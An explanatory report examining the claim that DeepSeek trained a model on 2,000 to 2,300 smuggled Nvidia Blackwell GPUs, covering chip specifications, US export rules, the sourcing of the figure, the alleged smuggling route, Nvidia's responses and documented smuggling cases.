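# The report that DeepSeek used 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled Nvidia B100 and B200 GPUs

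## The chips, the export rules and DeepSeek

In December 2025 a press report alleged that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was training its next model on 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled Nvidia B100 and B200 chips. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) relays the figure. Both chips belong to Blackwell, the generation of AI chips Nvidia launched in late 2024, and exporting them to China requires a US licence.

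*Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’* (Alleyne, 2025) described the smuggling allegation as unverified on 11 December 2025. A US official spoke about DeepSeek's chips in February 2026. DeepSeek released its next model family, DeepSeek V4, on 24 April 2026, and in November V4's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were analysed for traces of the hardware used to produce them.

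### What a GPU does in training

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, but neural networks use similar arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. To train a language model, a developer runs text through it, compares the model's prediction for each next word with the actual word, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. The developer repeats this with more text many thousands of times.

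The size of a model and the amount of training text determine how much arithmetic training requires. Training time then depends on the number of chips, the speed of each, and how much of that speed the developer can use in practice, which is often less than half. No single chip has enough memory to hold a large model during training, so developers split the work across hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Any chip waiting for data sits idle. A count of chips therefore means little unless the type is known, and the first US export rules covered the speed of the links between chips as well as the speed of the chips themselves.

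Analysts often convert different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100 belongs to Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China by the research institute Epoch AI, bases the conversion on "dense" 8-bit operations per second, which measure how fast a chip multiplies short numbers when it cannot skip any of them.

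### The B100, B200 and GB200

The B200 is the standard Blackwell chip for data centers, and the B100 is a variant that draws less power. According to Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on supercomputing hardware, the B100 was meant to let manufacturers put a board of eight B100s in a server built for eight H100s without redesigning the power supply or cooling. The GB200 is a module with two B200s and a Grace, Nvidia's general-purpose processor, on one board. The B200 and GB200 speeds below come from Lockwood, and the others are Nvidia's published specifications, rounded.

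| Chip | Power per GPU | Dense 8-bit operations per second | Usual packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 700 W | about 1,980 trillion | Eight-GPU server |
| B100 | 700 W | about 3,500 trillion | Eight-GPU server |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 4,500 trillion | Eight-GPU server |
| B200 in a GB200 | 1,200 W | 5,000 trillion | 72-GPU rack |

A B200 in an ordinary server is therefore nominally equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. The reported 2,000 to 2,300 chips would be equivalent to about 4,500 to 5,200 H100s if they were all B200s, or about 3,500 to 4,100 if they were all B100s.

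Smugglers and their clients reportedly prefer eight-GPU servers because they are smaller and easier to move unnoticed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. A few people can load one of these servers, a design Nvidia calls HGX, onto a truck. The GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one rack, with 18 trays of processors, nine trays of switches, cable cartridges down the back and plumbing for liquid cooling. By Lockwood's figures, it draws around 120 kilowatts and costs around $3 million. For data centers that cannot supply that much power to a single rack, Nvidia has a version that spreads the 72 chips over two.

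At eight chips per server, 2,000 to 2,300 chips would fill 250 to 288 servers. Notebookcheck reported that dealers in China were asking 3 million to 3.5 million yuan for a server with eight B200s in mid-2025, about 50% more than comparable US prices. At that rate, all the servers would have cost between 750 million and 1 billion yuan, or very roughly $105 million to $140 million. DeepSeek's owner could plausibly have spent that much, given its earlier spending.

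The mention of the B100 is a little odd. Nvidia does not publish unit sales for each chip, so it is hard to know whether the B100 ever sold in volume, but the smuggling record gives some reason to doubt it. Epoch AI compiled the known cases of diversion and resale from indictments and investigative reporting, and none involves the B100, while the largest of them involves the B200. A mid-2025 *Financial Times* investigation of the Chinese grey market found that the B200 had become the most sought-after chip and was widely available. The server in the Tom's Hardware account is also the HGX B200. Some B100s may still have reached China, but "B100 and B200" may just be a loose way of saying "Blackwell", in which case the chips would have been mostly or entirely B200s.

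### The US rules on sales to China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. Its first rules on AI chips, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the links. Its chips already had tiny electrical fuses that it could blow after manufacture to switch off defective parts. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, explains how Nvidia used these fuses to turn the A100, its best chip at the time, into a legal A800. The H800, a version of the H100 for China, also needed some minor re-engineering. Both kept their full processing power and were good enough that Chinese companies had almost no reason to smuggle the originals.

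Former members of the government told CSIS that officials had understood the problem by December 2022, but the department did not change the thresholds and bar the A800 and H800 until October 2023. Nvidia then made a weaker Hopper chip for China, the H20. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, after which China discouraged imports.

In early December 2025, an exporter needed a licence to send China any Blackwell chip or any of the stronger Hopper chips (the H100, H200 and H800). BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant refusal. The licence requirement also applied to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, such as a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that this had been the rule since November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements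 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Offshore access, where a Chinese customer rents chips that belong to someone else and stay in a data center outside China, was generally lawful, subject to limits on end use and to sanctions lists. Epoch AI still described it that way in April 2026.

On 8 December 2025, in the same week as the first reports about DeepSeek, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) recounts. The formal change came on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since then BIS has considered applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, on several conditions:

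- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay orders from American customers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

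The relaxation did not extend to Blackwell chips because the rule sets a limit of 21,000 on "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 comes to about 15,800 (1,980 times 8), a B100 to about 28,000 and a B200 to 36,000. Anything over the limit stays under the presumption of denial. Chinese companies therefore gained a legal route to a better Hopper chip, but the B100 and B200 remained as illegal to export to them as before.

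Exports of the H200 were limited too. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Beijing was also holding up deliveries. In August it let the first ones through to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

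Sales picked up for a while. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But in mid-November Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong at the time because Beijing had not yet let them in.

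The same month, the United States moved to restrict offshore access to advanced chips. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for such chips in any data center worldwide that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also adds a licence requirement for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. This requirement has an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Sellers with deals under way have 90 days to get the new licences (Johnson, *Commerce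 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

As of December 2026, a Chinese company cannot expect a licence for Blackwell chips. It can in principle get H200s if both governments agree, though Nvidia has stopped sending them, and it can no longer count on renting American chips abroad. Anything DeepSeek did in 2025 falls under the older, looser rules on renting. All these rules are US law only. Epoch AI notes that reselling the restricted chips inside China is not a crime under Chinese law, which helps explain why dealers could advertise them openly on Chinese social media.

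### DeepSeek and its known chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 to trade by algorithm. By 2019 it was the top-ranked fund of its kind in China, according to CSIS. Such firms often run their own data centers and employ people who are good at making hardware run fast. In July 2023 High-Flyer spun off its AI research as DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, with Liang as chief executive and the fund as owner and backer.

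Liang had 100 GPUs in 2015, by his own account, and 1,000 in 2019. The usual figure for High-Flyer is roughly 10,000 A100s by 2021. CSIS, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that the company had more than 10,000 by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China held as many, and had spent 1.2 billion yuan on two data centers. Whichever date is right, High-Flyer bought these chips legally, before the first export controls.

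DeepSeek became famous for doing a lot with modest hardware. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a model released in December 2024, disclosed a cluster of 2,048 H800s and 2.788 million GPU-hours of training, or about 57 days if every chip ran around the clock. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day.

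The H800 claim has held up fairly well. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks make sense mainly for chips with slow links between them, and slow links are what distinguish the H800 from the H100. CSIS takes this as strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s and that they were sufficient for V3. This evidence doesn't rule out that DeepSeek also owned other chips. Some Chinese media reported that the company trained R1 on H100s, which were never legal to export to China, and DeepSeek would have had an obvious reason not to disclose that.

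The cluster used for one training run also doesn't show how many chips a company has in total. The company needs more chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving the finished model to users. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the semiconductor consulting firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips. CSIS gives the firm's breakdown as 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 A100s. The sources are anonymous, so the breakdown deserves some caution, but the H100s in it would mean that DeepSeek was suspected of having banned chips before the Blackwell story.

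Another 2,000 to 2,300 chips would be a small addition to a stock of that size. The V3 cluster had almost the same number of chips, but B200s would each be more than twice as fast. With the same efficiency, a cluster of that many B200s could have repeated the whole V3 training run in about three and a half weeks.

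## Where the figure comes from and when it was published

The range of 2,000 to 2,300 chips appears in one article on PhoneArena, a website mainly about smartphones. PhoneArena attributed the number to The Information, a subscription technology news site. The free preview of The Information's report has a vaguer number, "several thousand", and no other outlet seems to have published the range in English, Chinese or Korean.

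### The Information's report and its retellings

The Information published *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* as an exclusive under a staff byline early on 10 December 2025. It cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who said that DeepSeek had been developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips and that smugglers had brought the chips in through data centers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. The opening paragraphs don't include a breakdown into B100s and B200s or any hint of where the six people work. The rest of the article is behind a paywall, so the range of 2,000 to 2,300 may or may not be in it.

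Other outlets picked the story up within hours. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) appeared the same morning and credited "unnamed sources". Several writers had evidently seen more of the report than its opening, or a fuller summary of it. Tom's Hardware, for example, mentioned the smugglers' preference for eight-GPU servers, which is not in the opening. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* gave a technical reason for wanting Blackwell chips, which have hardware that speeds up sparse attention, a technique that reduces computation by having a model look back at only selected parts of a text. The Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components*, from South Korea, added that DeepSeek had been getting Nvidia chips through indirect channels for two years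 and had not answered The Information's request for comment.

None of these three gave a range. *Nvidia says no concrete evidence yet in alleged DeepSeek GPU smuggling case* (2025), from Taiwan's DIGITIMES, didn't give one either, but it drew on Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware and so could only repeat what they had reported.

| Outlet | Number of chips | Type of chip | Source it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
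| The Information | "several thousand" | Blackwell | Six people with knowledge of the matter |
| Tom's Hardware | "several thousand" | Blackwell | The Information |
| The Decoder | "thousands" | Blackwell | The Information |
| The Asia Business Daily | "thousands" | Blackwell | The Information |
| DIGITIMES | "thousands" | Blackwell | Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware |
| PhoneArena | "several thousand", then 2,000 to 2,300 | B200 and B100 | The Information |

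This is weak evidence at best that the original report did not include the range. A specific figure would have been one of the report's most quotable details, yet three writers who had other details from it all wrote "thousands". They may simply have been repeating the headline claim.

"Several thousand" is also an odd way to describe 2,000 to 2,300. "Several" normally means more than two, and an editor with that count would more naturally have written "about 2,000" or "more than 2,000". PhoneArena introduced the range with the words "more specifically", presenting it as a more precise version of the same count. The two numbers could both be right if the range instead described a single shipment or cluster and "several thousand" described everything DeepSeek had.

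The alleged operation would be larger if "several thousand" meant, for example, 5,000 B200s. These would have the nominal speed of about 11,000 H100s and fill 625 eight-GPU servers. At the dealers' mid-2025 prices, they would have cost DeepSeek about 1.9 billion to 2.2 billion yuan, more than twice as much as 2,000 to 2,300 GPUs.

### The date of the PhoneArena article

The PhoneArena article is about two months older than the US official's statement, which Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) dates to 23 February. But the article's text has no date on it, so anyone who finds a copy saved in March 2026 could easily mistake the figure for a later detail, perhaps leaked by someone in the government, that backed the official up.

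The best clue to the date of PhoneArena's article is its statement that President Trump had approved the sale of the H200 to China "last week". Fortune (2025) dates Trump's announcement to Monday 8 December 2025, which puts the article in the following week, between about 14 and 21 December. "Last week" cannot refer to the formal rule change in January 2026, because the article's first lines say that DeepSeek rose to the top of Apple's App Store "early this year" and then place that event in early 2025.

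PhoneArena also wrote that the Justice Department had "recently" broken up an operation that smuggled $160 million of Nvidia chips. The department described this case in a press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, last updated on 9 December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a Houston company, had pleaded guilty on 10 October, but the release drew on newly unsealed court documents, and in it the department announced charges against two more men, whom agents had arrested on 28 November and 3 December.

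The numbers PhoneArena gives its articles point to the same week. The DeepSeek article's number is 84 higher than that of *Gemini app now delivers an improved Google Maps response*, which a copy of PhoneArena's front page from 13 December shows as ten hours old. The same page lists 23 articles from the previous two days, and at that pace the site would have used another 84 numbers in about a week. This estimate assumes that the numbers run in order of publication, but it agrees well with the other clues.

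The article also doesn't mention the official's statement. A writer covering DeepSeek's Blackwell chips in March 2026 would hardly have left out that a senior Trump administration official had just confirmed the main allegation.

No known independent report from March 2026 gives the range of 2,000 to 2,300 GPUs. The Information's list of its DeepSeek coverage has nothing between 9 January 2026, when it reported that V4 was expected within weeks, and 3 April, when it reported that V4 would run on Huawei's chips. In a separate smuggling case in March, federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a cofounder of the American server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and prosecutors did not name Supermicro in the case.

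### Two possible mix-ups

If the range was not in The Information's report, PhoneArena must have got it from somewhere else. Two other numbers in the news at the time are close to the ends of the range. PhoneArena may have confused one or both of them with the number of chips DeepSeek smuggled, but this is conjecture.

The figure of 2,300 comes from a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which PC Gamer summarised in *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The newspaper traced 32 GB200 racks from Nvidia's customer to their eventual user. At 72 chips per rack, that makes 2,304 chips, which PC Gamer rounded to 2,300. Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley, bought the chips from Nvidia. Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres sold the racks for around $100 million to Indosat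 Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, which had already secured the Shanghai AI startup INF Tech as a customer for them.

PC Gamer's account of this deal contradicts itself. Its headline describes the chips making their way to China, and it reports that the servers arrived on "Chinese shores" in October. But it also reports that export-control lawyers told the *Journal* that the arrangement complied with US rules. Those rules effectively barred GB200 racks from China, so the racks more likely stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely. A month before the DeepSeek story, at least one headline had therefore already described a probably lawful deal as 2,300 Blackwell chips reaching China through Southeast Asia. Someone writing quickly about smuggled Blackwell chips could have picked up that number.

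The other possible source of the figure is the cluster of 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. Tom's Hardware mentioned this number in its article on The Information's report, a few paragraphs below "several thousand", so anyone who used that article as a source would have come across both. PhoneArena's article also mentions the H800, as one of the chips that DeepSeek was supposedly using instead of Blackwell.

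Rounded down to the nearest hundred, 2,048 and 2,304 give the two ends of the range. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers like to build clusters in powers of two or in multiples of a standard rack, so numbers a little above 2,000 are common. DeepSeek could well have bought about as many Blackwell chips as it had used H800s because it already knew how to run a cluster of that size. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 forensic study of model weights, also arrived at a similar number for one of the V4 models. It used a separate calculation and was published eleven months too late to be PhoneArena's source.

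Each explanation also has specific problems. The Indonesian deal involved a different Chinese company and GB200 racks, whereas PhoneArena wrote about B200s and B100s. The V3 cluster consisted of older chips that DeepSeek had disclosed. PhoneArena's article mentions neither the *Journal* nor INF Tech and credits the range to The Information alone. The simplest explanation is still that the range was in the paywalled text and the other outlets did not report it.

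### How much the sources can support

Six is a lot of sources for a story like this. In the same list of DeepSeek coverage, The Information's other exclusives about the company's plans and finances cite between two and five people. Six people are less likely than two to share the same mistake if they learned what they knew separately, but it is unclear whether they did. Six employees of one server dealer might all be repeating what one colleague told them. Agreement between a DeepSeek engineer, a customs broker and a data center contractor would be strong evidence.

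The Information has also been broadly right about DeepSeek before. In January 2026, citing two people, it reported that DeepSeek's next model would be called V4 and would probably launch in the coming weeks. The name was correct, but the model didn't launch until late April. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, so the two people may have been right about its intentions in January. Still, this record suggests that The Information's sources are more reliable on what DeepSeek is doing than on exact numbers and dates.

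People involved in smuggling the chips would probably know that the servers went to DeepSeek and roughly how many they had handled themselves, but they would have no particular reason to know the total if DeepSeek bought from more than one dealer. Someone inside the company might know how many chips a training run used but not how each one entered the country. "Several thousand" is about as precise as one would expect from combining such accounts. A range only 300 chips wide would need a better source, such as an inventory, a purchase order or a person who managed the cluster.

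In estimating chip smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that reports of diverted chips are accurate about 80% of the time, with a plausible range of 61% to 94%, and then made further allowances for each case. These figures are the analysts' judgement rather than measurements, and they count an indictment as stronger evidence than press reporting. A little below 80% seems a reasonable starting probability for the claim that DeepSeek had a substantial number of smuggled Blackwell chips, but it would be too high for the exact count.

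DeepSeek does not appear in Epoch AI's April 2026 tables of alleged smuggling cases. Its absence is only weak evidence against the story, because the tables mostly list middlemen who divert or resell chips, and The Information names none in the opening of its report. The alleged quantity is also a small share of the trade. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and 2,300 B200s would be less than 1% of that.

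Other outlets repeated the claim without adding to its six sources. DIGITIMES relied on Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware, which both relied on The Information, so all four articles rest on the same reporting. No one backed the claim with physical evidence at the time. Unemployment Labs notes that the press reports and official allegations before its own study included no published technical evidence.

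PhoneArena's article shows no sign of original reporting, so the range can be no more reliable than its source. Some of the article's other details can be checked, and they are roughly right but imprecise. PhoneArena wrote that smugglers got more than $160 million of chips into China, but the Justice Department's figure covers chips that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export", and China was only one of the destinations. PhoneArena also wrote that Nvidia had "added" a way to verify where its chips are, but The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia was still developing it. The article called Huawei's Ascend 910B the best Chinese AI chip one sentence after mentioning its successor, the 910C.

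In the first two cases the writer had simplified a detail from a real source, so the range is unlikely to be invented. It could easily be a real number taken out of context, such as a count of one shipment or a comparison with V3. The pairing of "B200 and B100", which appears in none of the other accounts, could have arisen the same way.

For these reasons, "several thousand" is better supported than 2,000 to 2,300, which is an unconfirmed, more precise version of the same figure. A subscriber could check whether The Information published the range by searching the full article. Even if it did, the range would still depend on what unnamed people knew about the size of DeepSeek's cluster.

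## How the chips are said to have reached China

The Information's report outlines the alleged route in its opening paragraphs. Outlets that retold the story added details that may come from the paywalled part of the report.

1. A company outside China orders Nvidia servers. The Information mentions only data centers in countries that are allowed to buy them. The Decoder and Tom's Hardware place these in Southeast Asia, and Tom's Hardware adds that the buyers were shell companies.
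2. Technicians install the servers and inspectors check them. The Information's opening doesn't include this step, but Bloomberg Law attributes it to the report. In The Decoder's version, Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the hardware. In the Tom's Hardware version, contractors for the server makers also confirmed that the site complied with export rules.
3. Once the inspectors have left, the smugglers take the servers apart. This is in The Information's opening.
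4. They bring the equipment into China in pieces, which is also in the opening. The Decoder adds that dealers moved it through customs "under false pretenses", and PhoneArena that they disguised it as other items. Tom's Hardware has it travelling in suitcases.
5. The buyers or their dealers put the servers back together in China. Only The Decoder spells this out, though the chips would be useless otherwise.

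Two outlets mention false customs descriptions in different words, so that detail probably comes from the full report. The claim about suitcases is more doubtful. Chang of DIGITIMES only repeated it second-hand, and the opening of Bloomberg's story doesn't mention it. A complete server with eight B200s weighs well over 100 kilograms, so a suitcase could hold only some of its parts, and moving 2,000 chips that way would take many trips. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a college student, but that case involved only six A100s.

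The purpose of building a data center and then dismantling it would be to pass the inspection. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker's order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was large enough to require an on-site visit by Nvidia staff. A single order for the number of chips attributed to DeepSeek might well have prompted a visit too. A working data center would be the most convincing thing to show the staff, who could confirm only where the servers were that day.

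A phantom data center of this kind would be expensive. The GPUs alone would draw about 2 megawatts if the operator switched them all on for a test, so the site would have to be one or more real data centers, not a warehouse. But the resale markup could have paid for it. At the dealers' mid-2025 prices, the markup on 250 to 288 servers would be roughly $35 million to $47 million, which would have to cover rent, power, labour, freight and everyone's profit.

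Size was probably only one reason for the reported preference for eight-GPU servers. To move a 72-chip rack, a crew would have to disconnect its cooling and cabling, and another would have to get it working again in China. An eight-GPU server works on its own. Its eight chips sit on one board, which accounts for most of the price, and a buyer could probably find a case, fans and power supplies locally. The Decoder also mentions easier maintenance, which matters because Nvidia doesn't service smuggled systems, so the owner has to repair them.

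### Nvidia's response

Nvidia dismissed the story in December 2025. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company hadn't "seen any substantiation or received tips of 'phantom datacenters'", which smugglers allegedly built to deceive Nvidia and its partners and then rebuilt elsewhere. The spokesperson added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive."

This was a fair comment on the public evidence, because The Information's opening doesn't identify any data center, dealer or country that an investigator could check. Nvidia had also argued for months that smuggled systems were a bad purchase. When the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months, Nvidia replied that building data centers with smuggled products was technically and financially inefficient, according to The Standard's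 *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*.

Nvidia said only that it had no evidence of this particular method, and did not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. The lack of tips is also weaker evidence than it seems, because inspectors fooled by the scheme would have had nothing to report.

Nvidia had dismissed claims of smuggling before. In spring 2025, during an argument with the AI company Anthropic over export controls, a spokesperson mocked "tall tales" about smugglers hiding "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in fake baby bumps or among live lobsters, Fortune reported. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also denied that there was diversion or evidence of it, according to two Bloomberg reports cited in a letter to Nvidia on the Senate Banking Committee's website. One of the reports is from 20 November 2025, three weeks before the DeepSeek story.

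At the time of that story, Nvidia was developing software to check where its chips are. Such software can estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange messages with servers in known places. The Decoder noted that the software could make smuggled hardware much harder to run, but only if enough operators adopted it. By December 2026 Nvidia had deployed a product for this purpose called Fleet Intelligence.

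In 2026 Nvidia's spokespeople put more emphasis on the argument that smuggling isn't worthwhile. After the Supermicro arrest in March, one called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" (Axios, *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, 2026). In May a spokesperson called it "a recipe for failure" (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026).

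In October an Israeli security firm, Lava, found 32 B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, through monitoring systems linked to the network of the state-owned China Telecom, as Liu first reported in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. Nvidia responded that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is more or less true of the world market but not of China, where smuggled chips made up about a third of AI computing power at the end of 2025, compared with about 3% worldwide, on Epoch AI's central estimate.

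On 1 December 2026, House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, and he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China.

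Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. The testimony does not mention DeepSeek.

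Huang's answers about one customer make "far-fetched" look like an overstatement. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had become its largest customer in Southeast Asia. Huang said that this followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centers, where Nvidia's staff "got the impression they did not want us to look" in some of the boxes, as Mollman reported. Nvidia had therefore already had a worrying inspection in the region six months before the DeepSeek story. The December statement could still be true, because unopened boxes are different from a dismantled data center, and Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

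### Documented smuggling cases

Several court cases and press investigations show how much of the alleged route smugglers are known, or at least alleged, to have used.

The $160 million case the U.S. Department of Justice announced in December 2025 involved H100s and H200s, not Blackwell chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling. They falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Prosecutors allege that others in the network bought chips through front buyers who claimed to be supplying customers in the United States or other unrestricted countries. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, SANDKYAN, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

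Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court had scheduled sentencing for 18 February 2026. The two other men had been charged but not tried when the department made its announcement. The case is good evidence that chips were shipped under false descriptions, but these chips left from warehouses in the United States, and the scheme did not require a phantom data center. Relying on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from the case as having reached China, not far below the 2,000 to 2,300 attributed to DeepSeek.

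The Supermicro prosecution is closer to the alleged route. The buyer was a company in Southeast Asia that, according to the indictment, could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered. Brokers allegedly sent most of them on to China. Prosecutors value the whole scheme at $2.5 billion, but Epoch AI notes that the servers they specifically claim reached China were worth only $510 million and went in April and May 2025. The diverted chips included B200s from April.

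Epoch AI equates the full $2.5 billion with about 80,000 chips. At that rate, $510 million would be about 16,000 chips, or seven to eight times the 2,000 to 2,300 in the DeepSeek story. If the prosecutors are right, large numbers of B200s were on their way to China months before The Information's report. Supermicro's cofounder denies the charges against him, which were still unproven when Gerut wrote about them in May 2026.

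Megaspeed may be the closest match to a phantom data center. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. Epoch AI estimates that most of the 50,000 missing chips were B200s. They may have been in storage or somewhere Nvidia hadn't looked, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. US authorities are investigating the company.

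The most concrete evidence of Blackwell chips in China came on 27 November 2026, when Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed them in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) explains how the reporters traced one system. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a newer version of the 72-chip rack, as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the loan documents included the rack's serial number. The reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Gigabyte would not name the rack's first buyer.

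A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. These findings come from loan filings, not a prosecution. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". It is unclear how the rack got to China, but its presence there shows that a preference for eight-GPU servers didn't keep all the big racks out.

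Gerut describes a failed attempt in which three people allegedly faked customer certificates and routed orders through sham buyers in Thailand. They tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in 2023, but a company's compliance checks stopped the deal. A later order for 500 servers also fell through. Nvidia is right that the controls catch some smugglers, but one case can't show what share they catch.

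Most of the alleged route is therefore plausible. Smugglers have used false labels and customs papers. They have allegedly also used sham buyers in Southeast Asia and brokers who moved B200s on to China. None of these cases documents a data center that was built, passed inspection and was then dismantled, so that part of the account still rests on The Information's sources. The cases also don't show that DeepSeek received the chips.

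DeepSeek could have bought the chips from a distributor in China rather than smuggling them itself. DIGITIMES reported that one Chinese distributor, Gate of the Era, had sold several hundred servers with eight B200s each by mid-2025, for a total of nearly $400 million. That is probably more GPUs than PhoneArena reported. A buyer might know little about how the servers had crossed the border.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

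Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total separately at each of these points and combined the results.

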